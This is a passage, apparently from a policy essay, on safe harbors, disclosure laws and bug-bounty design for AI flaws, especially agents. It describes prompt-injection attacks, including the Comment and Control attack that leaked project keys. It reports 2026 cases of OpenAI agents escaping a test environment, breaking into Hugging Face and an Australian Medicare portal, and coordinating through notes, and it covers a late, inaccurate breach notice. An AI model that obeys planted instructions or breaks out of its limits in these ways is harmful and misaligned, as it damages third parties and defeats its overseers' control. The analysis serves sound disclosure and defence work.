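OpenAI's promise is the broadest of these. The company extended it after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, which suggests that at least one company could be persuaded. Under OpenAI's bounty terms, jailbreaks earned no reward, but model research that followed the rules still had safe harbor. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty follows the same rules with some additions, so the promise presumably applies there too.

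To rely on OpenAI's promise, a finder must use only her own accounts, stop if she reaches other people's data, and keep security vulnerabilities confidential until OpenAI allows publication. The company aims to give permission within 90 days but doesn't guarantee it. It also tells finders to test only systems in scope but treats model behavior as out of scope for rewards, which makes it harder to tell which model tests the promise protects.

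Anthropic's disclosure policy is narrower. The policy defines good-faith research as testing solely to find a reportable vulnerability, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Finders may do only the minimum needed to prove a flaw exists. That rule is sensible for a website that leaks chats, but it could discourage someone who needs hundreds of attempts to measure how often a model misbehaves. People in Anthropic's jailbreak program have clearer permission, in exchange for strict confidentiality.

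Google and Meta appear to promise protection only for security research, which may not cover a finder who tests their chatbots for dangerous advice. The clearest commitment that applies to xAI comes from a European code, discussed below, and covers outside evaluators rather than finders in general.

### What a company can't promise

A company can give up its own right to sue, but prosecutors don't need its consent to bring charges. GitHub promises not to notify law enforcement, yet the police may learn of a test from someone else. The company's permission would still be good evidence in the finder's defense, as long as she did only what it allowed.

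The promise also can't protect her from other companies, such as the furniture shop whose server her assistant entered in the earlier example. It doesn't change the law on images that are illegal to possess, either. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that company safe harbors cover only civil claims, and they recommend that governments protect researchers who test for illegal content.

The promise is even less certain when testing crosses borders. A finder in Germany may test a California company's model running on a server in Ireland. Each country's courts apply their own criminal law, and some may give little weight to terms written with US statutes in mind.

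### The US Justice Department's charging policy

Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the CFAA. HackerOne's definition of good faith closely follows the department's. The policy applies even when the company has promised nothing, so it protects some researchers whom private safe harbors don't cover.

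The department wrote the policy as guidance to its own prosecutors, so a defendant can't enforce it as a legal right, and a later administration could withdraw it without asking Congress. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. It also doesn't protect someone who claims to be a researcher but finds a flaw and then demands money from the owner, because that isn't acting in good faith.

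The word "security" is again the main difficulty for AI research. Stealing a user's email through a prompt injection clearly involves a security flaw, but measuring bias in loan advice may not. HackerOne asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

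Most tests of model behavior that finders run on their own accounts carry little risk of prosecution. Legal uncertainty matters more for tests of agents, because testing an agent's behavior can involve accessing someone else's system.

### Protection by statute

A law protects finders more firmly than a company's promise or a prosecutor's guideline, because it binds the courts and is harder to withdraw. Belgium introduced legal protection for finders in February 2023 and kept it, with changes, in its 2024 cybersecurity law. Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law by decree in December 2025. That same month, Dan Jarvis promised a legal defense in the UK for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards.

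| | Belgium | Portugal | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In law since 2023 | Enacted in December 2025 | Government intention in December 2025 |
| Owner's permission | Not normally needed | Not needed | Not settled in the announcement |
| Purpose | No intent to defraud or harm | Only to find flaws and improve security | To find and share vulnerabilities |
| Reporting | First notice to the owner and national authority within 24 hours, full report within 72 | Immediate notice to the owner and national authority | Not settled in the announcement |
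| Limits on testing | Only what is necessary and proportionate | Only what is necessary; no phishing, malware or disruption | Unspecified safeguards |
| Other conditions | No publication without the authority's consent | No financial gain beyond normal pay; deletion of data within 10 days of a fix | Not settled in the announcement |

The deadlines suit a professional who knows the law. Someone who finds a flaw on Friday, spends the weekend confirming it and reports it on Monday could miss Belgium's first deadline. An accidental finder probably won't know about the deadline, though she may not have committed an offense.

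Portugal's legal exemption for unsolicited testing doesn't allow testing for financial gain. A salaried researcher can receive her normal pay, but a freelancer who tests a site in the hope of a reward may not qualify. The law also exempts tests that the owner has agreed to, so a bounty hunter who stays within a published bounty's scope should be safer.

Suppose the furniture shop in the earlier example is in Belgium. A finder who sees that changing a digit opens another customer's order could stop there and report it to both the shop and the authority. If she copies the customer's name and address, or tries 50 more order numbers, a court may decide that she went further than necessary. In Portugal, she could also lose the exemption by copying the customer's details, because it doesn't cover violations of data protection law.

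These laws cover vulnerabilities in computer systems, so they are a poor fit for flaws such as biased advice or a chatbot that swears while playing a pirate. They protect finders from criminal charges but not from account bans. They also don't bind US courts, so a Belgian finder who follows every rule could still be sued in California.

Legal protection has narrower conditions than a good company safe harbor, but it applies even to companies that never published one. This benefits people who find flaws in AI products, since Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at more than a third of the vendors they surveyed.

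### Laws that make vendors listen

Protecting finders achieves little if nobody reads their reports. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including phones, smart speakers and installed software. From December 11, 2027, it requires manufacturers of these products to provide a contact address for vulnerability reports, follow a coordinated disclosure policy and fix vulnerabilities without delay.

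One part, in force since September 11, 2026, requires manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must also send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A good-faith finder's demonstration doesn't trigger these deadlines, because the duty requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability. Vendors therefore needn't fear that every bounty report will lead to an emergency notice.

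The Act doesn't require manufacturers to pay finders or promise not to sue them. It may not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, even though it covers the same company's desktop app. It concerns cybersecurity, so a vendor can comply without accepting reports of biased or dangerous advice.

The UK already has a smaller duty of this kind. Since April 2024, makers of consumer smart devices, such as doorbells and televisions, have had to publish a contact for security reports and say when the reporter will get an acknowledgment and updates. This addresses the long silences that bug hunters ranked as their worst problem, but only for those devices.

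For the most capable AI models, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to the 2024 proposal. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models. They also agree not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing or publishing, so the promise covers bans as well as lawsuits.

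In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, create a significant risk to public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days, which is much better for an academic than an indefinite ban.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these promises, and Meta refused to sign. Companies choose the evaluators using criteria they publish, and the access is for evaluating large-scale risks such as biological weapons. The promises therefore don't protect a user who happens to see a stranger's chat or a researcher whose application the company rejects.

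### Would protection shelter criminals?

Companies fear that data thieves would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues mainly reply that a legal safe harbor depends on what people did, not on who they claim to be. Someone who sells stolen data or demands a ransom has broken the conditions and gets no protection. Withholding permission mostly affects people who would have followed the rules, because criminals don't wait for it.

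This is a strong reply for lawsuits, because a court can examine the evidence afterward. Some cases will still be difficult. A person might copy a thousand customer records, fail to find a buyer and then report the flaw. Sophos faced a similar doubt about the researcher it paid in 2022. A safe harbor that requires finders to report promptly and stop at the first private record makes it harder for such a person to claim good faith.

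The reply is weaker for promises not to ban accounts. If a developer lets someone keep asking about a dangerous pathogen while staff check whether he is a researcher, the model may give him useful answers in the meantime. Klyman and colleagues suggest reviews either before a test or after a suspension. For the most dangerous subjects, reviewing people before they test seems clearly better. For tests of bias or rude language, a developer could allow the research first and investigate later, since a mistake would do little harm.

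Longpre and colleagues believe that the benefits of wider research outweigh the added risk, but they call for more empirical analysis of that trade-off. That analysis would require developers to publish how often people abused research exemptions and how many legitimate researchers they banned.

### Do safe harbors bring in more reports?

No published study appears to have measured how many more reports a safe harbor produces. The best evidence is about hunters' preferences. Most of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed considered programs without a safe harbor risky, and some refused to join them. A program that dropped its safe harbor would therefore probably lose some finders. But if those finders moved to another program, companies might still hear about the same number of flaws overall.

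HackerOne could test its own claim by comparing valid AI reports before and after programs adopted its optional AI text with reports to similar programs that hadn't adopted it. Each program has a clear adoption date, because a company that enables the text can't switch it off without HackerOne's help. The comparison would need to exclude companies that raised rewards or widened their scope at the same time, and to count first-time reporters separately, because they are the people a legal promise is most likely to bring in.

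Belgium's law offers another possible test, but counting reports to the national authority would exaggerate its effect. Finders had to report to the authority to be protected, so the number of reports could rise even if people found no more flaws than before. It would be better to count the distinct flaws that Belgian companies learned about from outsiders, and compare that with the count in a country whose law stayed the same.

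## When the flawed system is an agent

Many flaws in agents are harder to prove than flaws in websites, and it is harder to work out who should hear about them. A website flaw usually appears on every attempt, and the finder can report it to whoever runs the site. An agent may follow a hidden instruction in one run and ignore it in the next, and the server it enters may belong to a company that has never heard of the finder or the bounty.

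### Proving a hijack that works only sometimes

OpenAI's safety program requires a hijack to work at least 50% of the time, but OpenAI doesn't state how many runs a finder has to make. If the attack works in 10 of 20 runs, the measured rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 27% to 73%. If it works in 15 of 20, the interval is about 51% to 91%, and the finder can be fairly confident that the attack qualifies.

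Assume that each run takes three minutes of her time at $50 an hour, plus 50 cents in usage fees, or $3 altogether. This table shows how many runs would put the whole interval above 50% if her results matched the attack's true success rate:

| True success rate | Runs | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 30 min | $30 |
| 80% | 15 | 45 min | $45 |
| 70% | 30 | 1 h 30 min | $90 |
| 60% | 110 | 5 h 30 min | $330 |
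| 55% | 420 | 21 h | $1,260 |

About half the time, her measured success rate will be below the true rate and she will need even more runs. OpenAI's first two safety rewards averaged $500, so proving that an attack with a 55% success rate qualifies could easily cost more than the reward. OpenAI may accept weaker evidence, but a finder who doesn't know this will either test too long or give up.

A script could do the runs for her, but OpenAI has controls against automated use of its products, and hundreds of scripted sessions might get her account suspended.

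The success rate also depends on the finder's choices. An assistant might obey hidden text on a furniture page when the user asks it to compare prices, but not when the user asks which chair comes in green. A finder can pick whichever request works best. She can also repeat the test and report only her best batch. An attack that works 40% of the time has a 24% chance of succeeding in at least 10 of 20 runs. If she tries five batches of 20, the chance that the attack succeeds at least 10 times in one or more of them is about 75%.

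The vendor can guard against this by repeating the test, but the vendor will make mistakes too. If the true success rate is 60%, there is a 13% chance that fewer than half of 20 new runs succeed. With only five runs, the chance rises to 32%. These mistakes matter more as platforms automate triage. Ng reported that by October 2026 HackenProof, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, was using AI to sort 70% of its submissions without human involvement.

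Showing that a vendor has fixed the flaw is just as hard. After 20 runs with no successes, the true rate could still be as high as 17%. A partial fix can also take a flaw out of scope while leaving users at risk. If a patch lowers the success rate from 60% to 40%, the attack no longer meets OpenAI's threshold, but it still steals mail from two in five of the users it targets.

### The case for paying for rare failures

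A minimum success rate keeps out reports that staff can't confirm. If an attack works 2% of the time, an engineer who tries it 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it work. The engineer would need about 149 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

An attack's success rate alone is a poor measure of its danger. If 100,000 people's assistants read a page with a hidden instruction that works 2% of the time, the attacker gets mail from 2,000 of them. An attack that works 60% of the time but reaches only 500 people would affect only 300. Attackers can also make repeated attempts, and someone who sends the same target 50 messages, each with a 2% chance of hijacking the target's assistant, has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

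Vendors can probably afford to accept reports of some rare failures. At 50 cents a run, 149 automated runs cost about $75. If 5% of such reports are real, the vendor spends about $1,500 on runs for each real one, less than the $2,000 that staff checks cost in the earlier example. But a report could still be true even if the failure didn't appear in any of the runs, so the vendor would miss a few real flaws.

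If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may be able to confirm a rare failure by checking its logs instead of reproducing it. A finder could supply the time and session number of the run in which the agent stole the mail. One confirmed case proves that the failure can happen, and the number of attempts that didn't trigger it helps the vendor judge how often it does. A fair rule would accept a confirmed rare failure if the harm is grave, such as leaked medical records, and keep the 50% threshold for failures that do minor harm.

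The clause on other harmful agent actions in OpenAI's rules sets no minimum success rate. But OpenAI wants finders to reproduce problems consistently, so someone with one success in 50 runs can't count on being paid.

### One injection, four companies

Suppose a shopping app uses another company's model and connects to the user's email through a tool server, a program that carries out actions the model requests. A stranger hides an instruction in a garden chair review on a marketplace website. The app fetches the page and passes it to the model, which follows the instruction and requests that the server send an email containing the user's recent messages. The server checks that the user is logged in and sends the email.

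Any of the four companies could have prevented the theft, and each has an argument for sending the report elsewhere:

| Company | What it could change | Why it might refuse the report |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to ignore instructions in web pages | No model resists every injection, and the app gave this one access to email |
| App maker | Ask the user before sending anything | The model obeyed the stranger, and the app maker can't retrain it |
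| Tool server operator | Limit who can receive automated email | It received a valid request from a logged-in user |
| Website owner | Remove hidden text from reviews | The page is harmless in an ordinary browser |

All four arguments are partly true, so the finder can't easily win the dispute. If each report takes two hours and 40 minutes, as in the earlier example, reporting to all four companies would take her almost 11 hours.

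Some researchers asked Longpre and colleagues where to report flaws that involved several AI developers, and the answer was often several places. Piao and colleagues describe a team that told several makers of commercial language models about attacks that use invisible text characters. The team received little response, and most of the makers did not fix the problem at the time.

Piao and colleagues also set out a view that would simplify these disputes. On this view, the test is whether an attack breaks a security property, regardless of how it does so. A command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether the attacker exploits a database or a language model. The email theft would therefore count, but this view doesn't settle which company should deal with it.

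The best first recipient is usually the company that gave the agent the permission the attacker abused, which in this example is the app maker. The app maker can add a confirmation step within days, and it knows which model and tool server the app uses, which the finder may not know. It should then pass the report to the model developer, who may be able to reduce the risk for thousands of other apps. This works badly if the app maker is a two-person startup with no security staff, so the model developer should also accept reports directly from finders.

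### Three vendors and one attack

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack he called Comment and Control, which he developed with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the attack worked on AI agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub that programmers use to review code or answer questions about it.

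These agents run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated tasks when, for example, someone proposes a change to a project. Guan hid instructions in places such as the title of a proposed change. The agent read the title, followed the instructions and leaked the project's access keys. An outsider allowed to propose a change could therefore obtain keys meant only for the project's owners.

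Guan reported the flaw in Claude Code Security Review through HackerOne. Anthropic rated it critical (9.4 out of 10) and paid $100, according to a copy of his post in ThreatCluster's *Comment and Control*. The average payment for a critical flaw in Walshe and Simpson's older data was 79 times as much. Anthropic replied that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The company blocked one command, `ps`, which lists running programs, and added security advice to the documentation.

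Blocking `ps` stops the attack Guan demonstrated, but an attacker could presumably get the same keys with a different command. Anthropic made both the model and the tool, so it could not blame another vendor, but its response left much of the responsibility with the programmers who install the tool. That would be reasonable if they knew the risk from the start, but many people would expect a tool for reviewing proposed code to handle a malicious proposal safely.

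Google and GitHub also paid bounties. None of the three vendors published a security advisory or obtained a CVE number, according to Claw Times, which cited The Register. Without an advisory, a programmer who installed an older version may not learn that it needs replacing, because security scanners generally rely on advisories. The finder's own post is then the main warning to users, which is a good argument against bounty terms that forbid publication.

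Vendors handled another 2026 case more conventionally. OpenAI's agents found and exploited several unknown vulnerabilities in Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores software packages. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how OpenAI reported the vulnerabilities to JFrog and how the two companies reproduced them and tested patches together. At least one of the vulnerabilities received a CVE number. OpenAI used Artifactory itself, so it had a reason to report the flaws without a reward. JFrog also clearly owned the code and could repair it, whereas no single company is clearly responsible for fixing a model's tendency to obey a stranger.

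### When there is no attacker

An agent can also do harm its user never asked for, even when no third party has planted an instruction to hijack it. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a restaurant table for Saturday. The restaurant is full, so the agent changes a digit in its booking link, opens a stranger's reservation and cancels it to free a table.

The restaurant's website has an ordinary vulnerability, and the restaurant might pay for a report of it if it had a bounty. But fixing the link wouldn't change the agent, which might do something similar on another site. A report about the agent would have to go to its developer. OpenAI's hijack clause wouldn't apply because no attacker's text was involved, so the finder would have to rely on the clause about other harmful actions.

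She would also have to show that the agent went beyond its instructions, which is hard if they were vague. If she wrote "get me a table, whatever it takes", the developer could blame her for the cancellation. To get such reports, a bounty program should publish a short list of things an agent must never do without asking, such as changing a stranger's booking. The finder could then compare the agent's actions with the list.

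The people harmed may know even less than the user. The stranger sees only that her booking has disappeared, and the restaurant sees a visit from an unfamiliar address. Neither knows that an agent was involved, much less which company made it.

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found out

In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and the agents were looking for material that would help them solve the test.

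OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble before the agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. In May, agents with tasks they couldn't complete began leaving notes for one another on the company's Artifactory server. Around May 26, an internal team saw some of these notes and some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the network. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the Artifactory server offline but resumed cyber tests on July 7.

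Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response. Outsiders have limited means of checking what happened before July 7. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13.

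Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in itself, when its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort alerts, flagged it. On July 16, the company announced the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said it had informed law enforcement. It had more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was behind them. It first tried to analyze the events with commercial models, but the requests contained real attack commands, so the models' safeguards blocked them. It then used an open model on its own machines. A finder who asks a commercial model for help understanding an agent's logs could be blocked in the same way.

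OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives July 16, based on an OpenAI talk.) On July 19 OpenAI received an alert about its own systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service and asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because of the attack and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its evidence. The two companies realized only then that they were investigating the same incident.

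### The email about Medicare

OpenAI's agents had entered an Australian government system several weeks earlier, but the government did not notice. On June 19, Australian time, an internal model was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance program, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

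OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack, and had documented it by August 12. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10, 84 days after the break-in according to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable*. OpenAI attributed the delay in telling the agency after the discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

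The notice went to an inbox where members of the public report vulnerabilities. Nobody at the agency saw it until a daily check almost 36 hours later. Staff started validating the report the following Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The email's wording may have contributed to the delay. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, the email opened by "notifying you of a security vulnerability" that OpenAI had found while reviewing its models' activity, and it ended with "Best". It did explain that a model had run instructions on the server, but someone sorting a queue of bug reports could easily read the first line and treat the email as a warning about a possible break-in, when one had already happened.

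The email also reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI stated that the model had retrieved some, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI's notice was late and, on this point, apparently wrong, which matters because a victim needs to replace stolen credentials quickly. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

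The two cases compare as follows:

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Who first noticed the break-in | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| How the victim learned of it | Its own monitoring | An email to a public inbox |
| How OpenAI learned of its role | A request to revoke credentials | A review of old agent runs |
| From break-in to that discovery | 7 to 9 days | Almost 8 weeks |

### Would a bounty have paid anyone?

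OpenAI's safety bounty would probably have paid nobody in either case. It covers active OpenAI products, but the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype. Hugging Face also couldn't have filed a report with OpenAI before July 20, because it didn't know whose agents had attacked it. Bounties are for outsiders, which excludes the OpenAI employees who saw the early signs.

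If an outsider had found the hole in the Medicare portal before the agent did, she would have reported it to Services Australia, and a prompt fix could have prevented this break-in. But she wouldn't have learned anything about OpenAI's model, which might have looked for another way to get the data. The government couldn't have told her about the model either. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach.

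Some outsiders had a chance to notice the agents' activity. On May 26, agents used Hugging Face users' publicly exposed access tokens to create a repository on the site, in what OpenAI believes was unrelated activity. Any of those users who noticed an unfamiliar project in her account could have reported it to Hugging Face, but she would most likely have suspected an ordinary thief. Her report could have led to OpenAI only if Hugging Face had collected similar reports and found a common source.

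### When the finder's own agent strays

A finder may use an agent for testing, and it can stray as OpenAI's did. Suppose she builds a copy of the furniture shop on her own server and tells her agent to look for ways into the order pages. The agent can't log in to the copy, so it searches the web for the shop's name, finds the real site, changes a digit in an order link and downloads a customer's address.

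The law on who is responsible for this is unsettled. Australia's government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the Medicare break-in was a crime and whether existing law suits AI systems. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles said it "definitely does raise questions" about whether someone had broken the law. If a government with its own lawyers is unsure, a person who finds a flaw can hardly be certain of her own legal position.

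Intent would probably matter most in a criminal case, since the main US and UK hacking offenses require the person to act intentionally or knowingly. The finder aimed the agent at her own server, which helps her. Her position would be much weaker if she had told it to use any means necessary, or watched it enter the real shop and let it continue. In a civil case, the shop might only have to show that she was careless, and the bounty's safe harbor wouldn't bind the shop. She could try to blame the agent's developer, who would probably point to terms that make users responsible for how they use the service.

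The risk of an accident depends partly on whether the test uses a bare model or a finished product. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the systems around it during a cybersecurity test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's surrounding software and instructions. As a hypothetical example, suppose a bare model does this in 1% of runs and the finished product in 0.01%. Over the 110 runs that a 60% attack requires, the chance of at least one accident would be about 67% with the bare model and 1% with the product. Demanding statistical proof can therefore increase legal risk, because it requires more runs.

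The safest approach is to block every internet address except the test server. OpenAI's test environment restricted internet access but let agents use Artifactory to install software, and they got out through that exception. A finder should install what the agent needs before the test and then close the connection. She should also keep a full log and watch for unexpected requests.

If the agent reaches a real company anyway, she should stop it, leave any copied data unopened and tell the company at once. The Medicare email suggests that her message should open by saying that her agent entered the company's system, list what the agent took or changed, and go to someone who handles incidents.

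### What program rules cover

Bounty rules give only partial guidance on testing with agents. OpenAI requires finders to follow the terms of any connected service, which protects those services. But if a service forbids automated access, a finder may have no legal way to test the agent's connection to it.

Many recent changes, such as Google's pause of its open-source bounty and HackerOne's identity checks, concern the reports that automated tools produce rather than the systems those tools interact with. Ng reported that, since October, HackerOne has also given customers more control over how many reports their public programs receive. An identity check at least links each report to a known person, even if an agent wrote it.

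Gray Swan's contest comes closer to a rule for agents, because a person has to direct any agent that competes and isn't allowed to ignore its misbehavior. Other bounties could adopt similar rules that allow agents on listed addresses, require a log and a way to stop the agent, and set out what a finder must do if it goes beyond those addresses. A program might also promise not to punish a finder who reports an accident within a day. Without that promise, she has a reason to delete the log and say nothing, and the company whose data her agent took may never find out.

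### Four ways to pay for agent flaws

Most bounties pay a single reward for a flaw that one vendor can confirm and fix. The following designs would suit agents better in some respects, but finders or vendors could exploit each of them:

| Design | What it encourages | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay by measured failure rate | Careful testing, including of less reliable attacks | Finders choose easy conditions; vendors choose hard ones |
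| Shared fund | One report about a flaw that involves several vendors | Vendors let others pay for their own flaws |
| Rewards for logs of harmful actions | Reports from users and victims who can't reproduce a failure | Users provoke or invent harm |
| Test environment supplied by the vendor | Cheap testing that harms nobody | Vendors make it safer than the product; finders exploit its quirks |

Paying in proportion to an attack's success rate would remove the sudden jump in reward at 50%. If a program pays $5,000 for any attack above that threshold and nothing below it, a finder with a 45% attack gains $5,000 by raising its success rate to 55%. She may spend days making the attack more effective when she could already demonstrate the flaw. If the program instead paid $10,000 times the success rate, the same improvement would earn her only $1,000.

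With a single maximum of $10,000, an attack that succeeds 2% of the time would earn $200, even if it exposed medical records. The vendor could set a higher maximum for grave harm, such as $100,000, which would raise that reward to $2,000. To prevent cherry-picking, the vendor should run the final measurement itself, using requests the finder hasn't seen. It should also test the same version of the agent that the finder did, so that it can't reduce the reward by patching the flaw first.

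These runs cost money, and false reports would multiply the cost. Since October, the team behind Firedancer, software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, has tried to deter spam by making finders destroy one SOL, the network's currency, for each report they want considered for a bounty. Finders don't get it back even if the report is a duplicate. For agent flaws, a refundable deposit equal to the cost of the runs would be fairer, because an honest finder can't know in advance what the vendor will measure.

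A shared fund would help most when a flaw involves several companies, like the email theft through the shopping app. Suppose the four companies agree to split an $8,000 reward. Each pays $2,000, and the finder files one report. But the app maker would save $6,000 if it could pass off a flaw entirely its own as a shared one. Companies that stay out of the fund may also benefit from the fixes without paying. An independent panel could divide the bill according to which company could most easily have prevented the harm, though the companies would have to trust it with details of their products.

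Paying for logs would reward people whom other bounties leave out. The user whose agent canceled a stranger's booking could submit the record of that session without proving that the agent would do it again. The vendor could check the submission against its own records, which makes forgery difficult. The larger danger is that a user sees an agent about to do something harmful and lets it continue in order to collect the reward. A program can reduce this temptation by paying as much for an action the user stopped as for one that went through. It should pay nothing if the user asked for the harmful action.

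The same channel could accept logs from victims who have no account with the developer. Hugging Face had server names, times and stolen credentials that OpenAI could have compared with its own records. If Hugging Face could have sent these to every large AI developer on July 16, OpenAI might have recognized its server that day instead of four days later. Such logs can contain other people's private data, so the developers would need to agree on what a victim may send and how soon developers delete it.

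Test environments are the easiest of the four to introduce. A vendor could give finders an agent with a fake inbox, a fake shop and free usage. The 420 runs needed to prove a 55% attack could then finish overnight without affecting a real company. Some vendors already run similar contests. TechRadar's *This security company is offering $10,000* reports that Cato Networks offered $10,000 to each of the first three people to compromise an AI workflow protected by its monitoring tool, and suggests that publicity was part of the purpose.

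An agent may also behave differently in a test environment. OpenAI's 100-fold difference shows how much depends on the software and instructions around a model. A vendor could supply an unusually well-protected agent for the test and advertise the lack of successful attacks. Finders could attack the software that scores the contest instead of the agent. The rules should specify whether a flaw in the scoring software counts, and the vendor should check whether a sample of the winning attacks works on the real product.

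A vendor that can make only one change should probably provide a test environment, because it saves the finder time and lowers their legal risk. Outsiders using one would not have caught either of the 2026 break-ins, however, unless OpenAI had let them test its unreleased models. For those models, it would be more useful to staff a contact point where any website owner could ask whether a strange visitor was the company's agent.
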